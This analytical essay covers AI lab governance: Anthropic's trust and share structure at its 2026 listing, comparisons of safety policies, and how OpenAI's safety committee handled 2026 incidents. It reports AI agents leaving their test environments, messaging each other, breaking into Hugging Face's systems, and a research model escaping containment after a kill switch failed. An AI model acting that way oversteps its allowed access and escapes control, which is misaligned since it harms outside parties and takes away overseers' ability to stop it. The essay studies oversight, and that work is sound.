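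Only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains from the original group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists three other trustees in October 2026: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic wants its trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Of these areas, the four trustees cover AI safety least well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

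The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect and remove directors. In 2023 that right covered one of the five board seats. Anthropic promised that the number would rise in stages, as time passed and the company raised money, to a majority within four years.

By 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them. It had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. None of them is a specialist in AI safety, though Narasimhan comes from an industry that routinely holds products back until trials are complete. The three seats outside the trust's control were held by the chief executive, Dario Amodei; the president, Daniela Amodei; and an investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi.

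The fourth trust director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. His departure left the trust's directors without a majority on the board. According to loops, the chief executive breaks ties on the board if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three that summer, Dario Amodei would have decided the question.

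Critics doubted from early on that the trust could resist Anthropic's stockholders. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It did not disclose the threshold, and critics argued in 2024 that outsiders therefore could not tell whether the trustees could do anything the stockholders opposed. Defenders replied that the trust's right to elect a majority of the board could not be changed without the trust's consent.

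Both sides may have been right about different documents. loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other share classes. Any means of dismantling the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement, or a voting agreement that might require the trust to choose directors in a particular way.

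### The share registration and the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a public offering of its shares. The same day, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law that the new investors could block the company's mission. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to change who would hold the votes by approving a special class of shares for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

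The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. It sets out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
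| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, from a single share | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors, with a single share | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares carry the same financial rights as its Class A shares but normally no vote. They are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N shares, through which the OpenAI Foundation appoints directors.

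The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to most questions that go to stockholders, including the election of directors outside the trust's seats. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing that percentage. It warns investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders even if they all agree, so the June warning about Wall Street no longer fits well.

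Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. He says 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The seven founders would then own about a tenth of Anthropic while controlling more than half of the general votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but doing so would not affect the special share.

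The founders decide by majority vote how to use that share. If they cannot agree, for instance because one has left and the other six are split evenly, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. The trust's share has no such limit, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. Until then, he writes, the founders will largely run it and can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

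This makes the Class E shares more important than they first appear. The founders' 50.1% is not enough to overrule the trustees, and employees who oppose an attempt to do so can block it. How much protection this gives depends on how large a majority of employees Anthropic requires and how freely they can vote against the people who run the company.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares were offered at $83 and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At the offer price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth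 almost $20 billion.

Nasdaq's rules do little to offset the founders' power. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", so Nasdaq doesn't require most of its directors to be independent. OpenAI had to promise California's attorney general that most of its directors would be independent, whereas Anthropic's trustees decide how independent most of its directors are.

### A disputed release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model on a Friday. On the Tuesday before, the trust's directors read the test results and conclude that the safeguards are too weak. Dario and Daniela Amodei disagree. The board still has seven seats and the tie-breaking rule of October 2026. The trust has filled its empty seat, so its directors have four votes.

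The four directors cannot just sign an order, because Delaware law normally lets a board act without a meeting only if every director consents, and the two founders would refuse. A meeting requires notice, and Daniela Amodei chairs the board. If Anthropic had the 48-hour rule that OpenAI adopted in 2016, the directors could vote on Thursday. The founders could avoid the vote by moving the launch to Wednesday, and the board would then have to withdraw a model customers were already using.

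If the meeting takes place in time, the board votes four to three to stop the release. The founders have no veto over board votes, but they need to persuade only one of the four to change sides. If the trust's fourth seat were still empty, the vote would be three to three, Dario Amodei would break the tie, and the model would be released on Friday.

Founders who lose the vote can use their 50.1% to replace directors in the seats outside the trust's control, but in this example those directors are already on their side. They cannot use it to remove the trust's four directors. Only the trustees can do that, and they could use the same power to replace a director who was about to give in to the founders.

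The trustees cannot stop the model themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic explicitly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and change who sits on the board. The trust agreement determines whether three of the four trustees could change the board in an afternoon or would have to wait for a formal meeting.

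The founders' remaining legal option is to overrule the trust with the employees' help. A vote among thousands of employees takes longer than a board meeting, so the model would probably still be on hold after Friday. But an override could also settle later disputes, because future directors would know the founders had used it once.

OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023, so they had to threaten to resign to influence the outcome. Anthropic has given its employees a legal role in the same kind of conflict. This could make a dispute less destructive, since employees could back the founders without leaving the company, or back the trust without losing their jobs. But it also gives a formal say on safety to people whose wealth depends on the share price, and after the listing they could see how much money a delay cost them.

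The law would allow the trust's directors to withhold the model, but would not require them to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of AI, but its directors must also weigh stockholders' interests. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may consider only the mission when they decide a safety question. An Anthropic director who thought the risk was small and the cost of delay large could properly vote to release the model.

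The directors would also need somebody to carry out the order, which would normally pass through Dario Amodei. If he refused, the same four directors could dismiss him, but they could then face the kind of collective opposition that defeated OpenAI's board. All seven founders, including several of the company's leading researchers, could object together. Any successor would have to work with the founders, who would still control half of the stockholders' votes.

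Anthropic's financial commitments would add to the pressure on its board. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal almost twelve years of sales at that rate, although sales had grown by 45% in three months. A short delay to one model would hardly affect Anthropic's ability to meet these commitments, but slowing development for a year would threaten the income it needs to pay for its computers. Amazon and Google, which supply many of those computers, could also put pressure on the board without needing votes.

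### What reaches Anthropic's directors

Directors can hold back a model only if they learn what is wrong with it. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, staff write a capability report on what a model can do and a safeguards report on whether the protections are good enough. Both go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who approves training and release decisions. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, these two share their decisions with the board and the trust, and the board also receives the reports.

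OpenAI's directors had nothing this regular in 2023, when an employee told one of them in a corridor about an unreviewed release. Sending the information to the trust is useful too, because trustees can hardly judge their directors' performance without knowing what the directors were told. But the reports reach the board after the chief executive has formed a view, and a director who wants to disagree has to rely on documents written by the chief executive's staff.

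Outside reviewers could correct for this. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer can confirm that staff wrote a safeguards report on time, but that does little to help a director judge whether the safeguards work.

### Twelve written policies compared

Anthropic's reporting is unusual among AI developers, at least on paper. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared the safety policies of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

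For each criterion, a company could score 0% (no mention), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% (an exemplary commitment). A promise that a company "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34% overall, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

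The order changes when the question is whether a committee of the board oversees the risks. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90%, while Anthropic scored 25% and the other nine scored 10% or less. Some of the related governance scores show how little one number reveals about a board:

| Company | Oversight by a board committee | Risk reports to senior managers and the board | Executive in charge of risk | Internal audit |
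|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Naver's board, or its risk committee, makes the final decision. On paper this is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, in which the board may reverse a decision managers have already made, yet the two received the same score. But Naver scored only 7% each for identifying and analysing risks, and its policy has almost no formal reporting, so its directors may hear very little about the questions they decide.

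Anthropic, by contrast, earned a high score for its reports but lost most of the points for board oversight because it has no committee dedicated to risk. The criterion also gives little weight to who chooses the directors, the area where Anthropic differs most from its competitors. A company whose chief executive chose the members of its board committee could therefore outscore one where independent trustees choose most of the board.

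G42, an Emirati company, also has a risk committee, but it consists of managers, so G42 earned 90% on a different criterion. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's policy. This connection is a reason for some caution about G42's third place overall.

Scores for written policies don't measure whether companies follow them. A company with strong private procedures may score lower than one with better written promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety documentation, despite having committed to share its test results. They also scored whether a commitment exists regardless of its quality, so a company could earn points for setting a danger threshold that no model would ever reach.

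Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a delay. His testimony is better evidence about a board than any of these scores because it concerns something the directors did. No comparable testimony exists about Anthropic's board or Naver's. The scores for Anthropic are also out of date, since the company replaced the policy in February 2026.

The low scores are still informative, because a company can easily write that its directors will review dangerous models, and nine of the twelve did not clearly do so. A company that copied the best commitment any other had made on each governance criterion would have scored 75% in that area, but the median score was 20%.

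### Founders and parent companies

At several large developers, a board could not hold out against the founder for long, regardless of its safety policy. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares the plan for Anthropic's founders to this arrangement. Meta's directors can lawfully refuse to release a model, but Zuckerberg can replace them at the next election. Anthropic's founders have a similar majority of the general votes but cannot elect most of the board.

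xAI, the developer of Grok, has become part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls and which sold shares to the public in June 2026. Directors who wanted to stop a Grok release would be opposing the person who runs the parent company and can outvote its other shareholders. xAI's written limits have also proved easy to change. It included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its safety policy and removed them from the final version, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

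Mira Murati set up Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Press reports that year said her vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. Her two days as OpenAI's interim chief executive may help explain why she would want clear control. Under this arrangement, the board could not remove her as OpenAI's board removed Altman unless she agreed, and the other directors can advise her on safety but cannot overrule her.

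A founder with this much power can also be good for safety. Nobody could have forced Zuckerberg, Musk or Murati to release a model they thought was dangerous, whereas OpenAI's directors lost to investors and employees within five days. But if the founder is wrong about the danger, or changes their mind about how much it matters, nobody else inside the company can stop them.

Google DeepMind is the main example of a laboratory that tried to get oversight independent of its parent company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never disclosed the members. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. According to a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021, they proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and a review board made up mostly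 of senior Google executives took on the oversight instead.

DeepMind's founders had scientific prestige and the support of a valuable workforce, but Google already owned the company and paid for its computers and salaries. The founders had no shares or contract that let them force Google to agree, whereas the directors of Ben & Jerry's at least had a signed agreement with Unilever. Anthropic was still independent when it created its trust, so its founders could write the trust's rights into the certificate of incorporation before the company raised most of its money.

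Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance in the SaferAI comparison, the third-lowest result. This score could be too harsh, because a laboratory inside a large company may have strong internal reviews that it does not describe in public. But the reviewers work for the company that wants to sell the product, and its board has many other businesses to oversee.

### What the EU's code asks of boards

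The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to an official standard for these boards. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and it asks signatories to divide the responsibility for that risk among four roles:

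- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks belongs to senior executives, who can assign parts of it to the managers of particular products.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one executive who is not also in charge of the business activities that create the risk.
- **Assurance**, which means checking that the whole process works, belongs to someone such as a chief auditor, with outside reviewers where appropriate.

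Signatories also have to give each role enough staff, money, information and computing power. They are expected to let employees raise concerns without retaliation, which would give a board another source of information when managers are silent.

The separation of roles addresses a weakness common among the companies SaferAI scored. Eight of the twelve scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. A board committee that hears from an independent executive and an auditor does not have to rely on the chief executive alone for information that few part-time directors could gather themselves.

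The code is much less demanding about power. It does not require the board's consent before a release, specify who should elect the directors, or require any of them to understand AI safety. Meta could satisfy the oversight provision with a committee of directors whom Zuckerberg can replace. Anthropic might argue that its trust is a suitable independent body, but trustees who occasionally choose directors do not clearly oversee how the company manages risk, so a board committee would be a safer way to comply.

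A low score from SaferAI does not prove that a company is breaking the code. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies that companies published after the Seoul summit, but a signatory can give the EU's AI Office a separate document. For example, Anthropic published a second framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues excluded because the older policy was more comprehensive.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

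## June to December 2026: OpenAI's safety committee during the agent incidents

The 2025 agreements gave OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) the right to halt a release and to oversee how the company develops its models. Less than a year later, the committee faced a failure that did not involve a release. Between May and July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of the closed environments where OpenAI was training and testing them. They entered parts of OpenAI's own network and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, all without being told to.

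The model mainly responsible for the incident was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the committee could not have prevented the incident with its clearest power, which was over releases. To prevent it, the directors would have had to learn about the tests while they were running and get someone to stop them.

Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests and eventually found four such incidents.

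### How long the warning took to travel

The main dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, and from Axios, Fortune and Not For Private Gain:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
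| 4–5 July | Agents crash an internal service, and the security team opens an incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, and they make the connection with Hugging Face |
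| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |
| 24 July | OpenAI says that the SSC is overseeing its review |

About eight weeks passed between the first signs and the discovery of what the agents had done. A board that meets quarterly might not have met in that time.

OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. If a director had asked those leaders that day whether the agents were contained, they could have honestly given a wrong answer. Better reporting from senior managers to the board would not have fixed this, because the managers' process model was out of date.

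OpenAI also had a better source of feedback in its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, but it did not use them on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because during the investigation OpenAI had improved its methods for finding this behaviour.

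It is much less clear when the directors found out. OpenAI said on 24 July that its review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026), so the committee must have known by then. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI's August account mentions neither the directors nor the committee.

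The outside investigation did not settle the question either. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. OpenAI limited their review to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That scope excluded the May observations and the June alert, which were the best opportunities to warn the board.

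The remedy depends on which failure occurred. If nobody told the committee, it needs its own source of information about internal tests. The reports that OpenAI promised it in 2024 cover current and future models and problems after release, so they could easily omit an alarming test of a research model. If the committee did know in June and let the tests continue, it needs better judgment or clearer rules for stopping tests. The committee's minutes could show which of these happened, as the minutes of Blue Bell's board did after the listeria outbreak.

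A change in management made the first problem harder to solve. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that the safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should be integrated with developing new models. Integration may help researchers notice problems sooner. But the EU's code of practice asks for a risk executive who does not also run the activities that create the risk, and Glaese's new title covers both research and safety.

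### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI stopped some work immediately after discovering the incident and restarted it piece by piece. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

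OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider August pause. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for successful results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August.

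OpenAI's announcement of the August pause uses only "we" and names neither the board nor the committee. The framework suggests that management made the decision, because it lets OpenAI's leaders approve or reject safeguards while the committee oversees them. The committee may have demanded the pause, approved it or heard about it later. Each possibility would imply a very different level of committee power, though the effect on the training run would have been the same.

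The pause is still useful evidence on Toner and McCauley's 2024 argument that self-governance cannot withstand the pressure for profit. OpenAI accepted an expensive delay that no law had clearly forced on it. But the public had just learned that its agents had attacked another company, and state officials were starting to ask questions. A board would find it harder to stop work over a danger that only its own experts could see.

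The next escape came on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model found a gap in the controls of a restricted training environment, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. The company paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. If the SSC ordered this pause, it would be the first known case of the committee stopping training instead of delaying a release.

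The failed switch was, in control terms, an actuator fault, which none of the legal agreements address. Directors can have a clear right to stop a model, good information and loyal engineers, and still be unable to stop it because the shutdown mechanism does not work.

During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This requirement could help part-time directors because managers would have to justify the work before it went ahead, much as they do for Aghion and Tirole's board that approves nothing without proof. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and the documents will protect the board only if it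 has someone who can find their flaws.

### The November rules

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, adds that training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A separate system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

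The reviews would have covered a gap in the committee's powers, since the danger in July came from a model that was still in research. They strengthen the board's check on management if the SSC can refuse to let a model move from research to staff use, because it can then act earlier, but they change little if managers conduct them and the committee only hears the results.

Directors cannot meet quickly enough to make the most urgent decisions themselves. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work, about an hour after detection. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws required 48 hours' notice for a board meeting.

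The directors' task is therefore to set the rule in advance and check that staff follow it. On 27 June the on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the test. If the rule made a pause the default, tired people who cannot tell what they are looking at would not have to make that decision. But they would also have a reason to classify an alert as false, so the committee would need to see the dismissed alerts as well as the pauses.

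### Astra and a new director

After the incidents, Astra was the first release on which the committee could use its power. The model was in public use by October, so the committee had either approved the release or at least not blocked it, depending on how the unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company works.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, had testified on 12 May that the committee had formally asked for two delays. His testimony is the most detailed public account he has given of how the committee uses its power, but it does not cover the committee's response to Astra or the escaped agents, which came later. An OpenAI agent left its first message for the others on the day he testified.

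Not For Private Gain was particularly concerned about Astra, which press reports said used a technique that made it cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. Researchers who worked on the problem later referred to a drop in the monitorability of "Astra-class models", which corroborates the decline itself. If a model's written reasoning no longer shows what it is doing, the committee loses a source of feedback on that model, no matter how many reports it receives.

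On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led alignment research and helped develop the method of training models with human feedback. He was later one of Anthropic's first trustees and worked for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer.

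In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a real risk of permanently losing control of AI "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, which implies that he expected the yearly risk to rise, but he stressed that these numbers were subjective. His main concern was that AI could soon do AI research by itself, with each improvement speeding up the next, before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably safe.

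He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He said outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. By that standard, his appointment is little evidence of OpenAI's safety until the committee does something outsiders can see.

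A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* was "sad and disappointed" by the news. The commenter argued that ties to OpenAI had made safety researchers less honest in the past, including Christiano and the commenter himself. A director owes loyalty to the organisation and knows its secrets, so he cannot speak about it as freely as an outside researcher can. Whether joining the board is worth this loss of freedom depends on whether Christiano can change decisions from inside.

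Christiano's appointment did improve the committee in two ways. It gave the committee a second specialist, alongside Kolter, who could question a test result without relying on management to interpret it. Christiano also does not sit on the company's board, so he is not overseeing a board he belongs to, as most of the other Foundation directors are.

### The dismissed employees' letter

In October, a week after OpenAI fired them, safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal body, the Mission Advisory Council. Their letter appears in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

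The letter is the dismissed employees' side of the story, and it describes the accusations only in order to answer them:

| Accusation or rumour | Their answer |
|---|---|
| They leaked information about AI designs that are harder to monitor | They did not, and the leak damaged their own work |
| Korbak and Balesni shared too much with outside organisations | They followed the norms of the time, while OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation |
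| Wang read an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked to lose it, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |
| Someone shared a memo meant for the board | OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond |

OpenAI could have had good reasons to dismiss them even if they acted in good faith. A company under attack from hackers and competitors has to protect its secrets, and an employee's belief that sharing them serves safety doesn't mean the sharing was allowed. The letter lacks the evidence needed to decide this, but it contains specific claims the committee can check, such as when Wang reported the email and whether Korbak's managers knew what he was sending to METR.

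If the committee accepted management's account of these dismissals without speaking to the employees itself, it would repeat the board's 2023 mistake of hearing only one side. The directors then relied on Altman's critics and did not interview the people who might have contradicted them.

Balesni's case is the most relevant to what directors can learn. According to Korbak and colleagues, he had discussed his work on monitoring with board members and top executives, and believed that senior people supported it. Directors who talk to a researcher can hear about a problem before several layers of management have summarised it. McCauley heard about the release in India in a similar way, but through a chance conversation, which is much less reliable.

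Fear can stop employees from telling directors about a problem even if nobody forbids it. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten employees notice a problem and each independently has a 20% chance of telling a director. The chance that at least one does is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If a few dismissals reduce each person's chance to 5%, the chance that a director is told falls to 40%. With only two witnesses, it falls from 36% to about 10%. The example shows why a board is less likely to hear about problems that only a small group with specialised knowledge notices. Only one OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages in May.

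California's AI safety law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, includes protections for whistleblowers. These are most useful when an employer plainly punishes someone for reporting a danger, and less so when the employer gives another reason, such as mishandling confidential information, because the employee may have to prove the real motive after losing the job. Colleagues deciding whether to speak up will see the dismissal long before a court rules on it.

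The three former employees asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to say clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The last request would take little effort to meet. The SSC could add a rule that any employee may take a safety concern to Kolter or Christiano, and that managers may not dismiss a safety researcher until the committee has reviewed the reasons.

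### What outside critics could verify

In September, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with its 2025 commitments. Three of the authors work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and two for Encode AI, both advocacy groups. The coalition had opposed the restructuring, so it was hardly a neutral judge, but it set out its evidence on each commitment and gave OpenAI credit on several. Its verdicts on the 20 commitments add up as follows:

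| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation still holds the shares that appoint directors |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC still has its contractual approval right |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The nonprofit has enough staff and resources |
| Partially compliant or uncertain | 2 | OpenAI has committees made up only of independent directors |
| Too early to judge | 2 | OpenAI appoints a second director who serves only the nonprofit |

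The largest group is commitments that the coalition could not check. Critics can see who sits on the board, but not whether the SSC receives the information it needs or whether its contract still contains the terms OpenAI promised. This group includes several of the commitments that safety most depends on.

The coalition argues that the Hugging Face incident casts doubt on whether the company's directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. This is the weakest of its three claims of a possible breach, because a serious accident does not show what the directors considered or whether they made the decisions that led to it.

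The charge about resources has more support. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. It had recruited people to give away money, but the coalition found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Without its own staff, a committee of part-time directors has to rely on the company's account of its failures.

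The third charge is that too many directors have business ties to OpenAI. The coalition counted six with such ties among the ten Foundation directors at the time. For instance, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Buying software from OpenAI is a fairly mild conflict of interest, but the agreement lets the company's board decide who counts as independent, and the board has not published its standard.

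The coalition also noted that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework promised further safeguards before any model reached a critical level, but OpenAI applied that label to Astra and only then announced that it would revise the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI had published a second, narrower policy to comply with California law and the EU's code. It can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation of that policy, but the policy mostly covers models released to outsiders. OpenAI's legally enforceable promises were therefore weakest for models inside the company, where the danger from agents appeared in July.

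A second assessment, *OpenAI Report Card*, marked the first anniversary of the agreement. The group behind it had written to California's attorney general in May to complain about the lack of independent oversight. The report card concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for board control "but not the intent". It counted two directors out of 11 who served only the nonprofit, and suggested that Christiano's appointment, six weeks before the deadline, looked like public relations. That judgment seems too dismissive given his qualifications, whatever OpenAI's motives for the timing.

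The report card is harsher on safety. It accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement and closing four safety teams in about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the July incident. OpenAI adopted the disputed mission wording as part of its restructuring. Not For Private Gain rated the mission commitment as met because OpenAI had not changed the mission since then.

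More worryingly, according to the report card, Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all held stakes in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. D'Angelo was on the SSC when it became independent in 2024. Delaying a model could reduce OpenAI's need for chips, so the committee should at least know about such interests before it votes.

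OpenAI has responded to its critics partly by asking for stronger rules. After the Hugging Face incident, it wrote to California's governor to support adding shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53. It has also disputed a watchdog's separate claim that it broke the law by releasing an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Required audits would give outsiders a way to check whether the company is keeping its existing promises, since its support for a future law does not show that it is.

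Public officials may get answers sooner than the advocacy groups because they can compel a company to produce records, which could include what it told its directors and when. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the incident, and Alabama's has sent OpenAI a subpoena. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

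### The pressure from a stock listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing in June, while the agents were already escaping from their test environments. In August its chief financial officer told employees that it would go public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the SSC's contractual rights will remain in force after the listing.

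New shares would only slightly weaken the protection against other shareholders removing directors. The coalition calculates that the Foundation's stake may have fallen from 26% to 22.3% when OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. With the smaller stake, other shareholders would need about 86% of their votes to remove a director, instead of 90%. If a listing created new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, they would need 83%.

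A falling share price is likely to put more pressure on directors than a hostile vote. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 1% drop would reduce the value of the Foundation's 22.3% stake by about $1.9 billion. This loss would exist only on paper until the Foundation sold shares, but it would exceed the $1 billion minimum that the Foundation planned to spend on grants in the following year. Directors who must ignore shareholders' interests in a safety decision would still see how much the decision cost their own charity.

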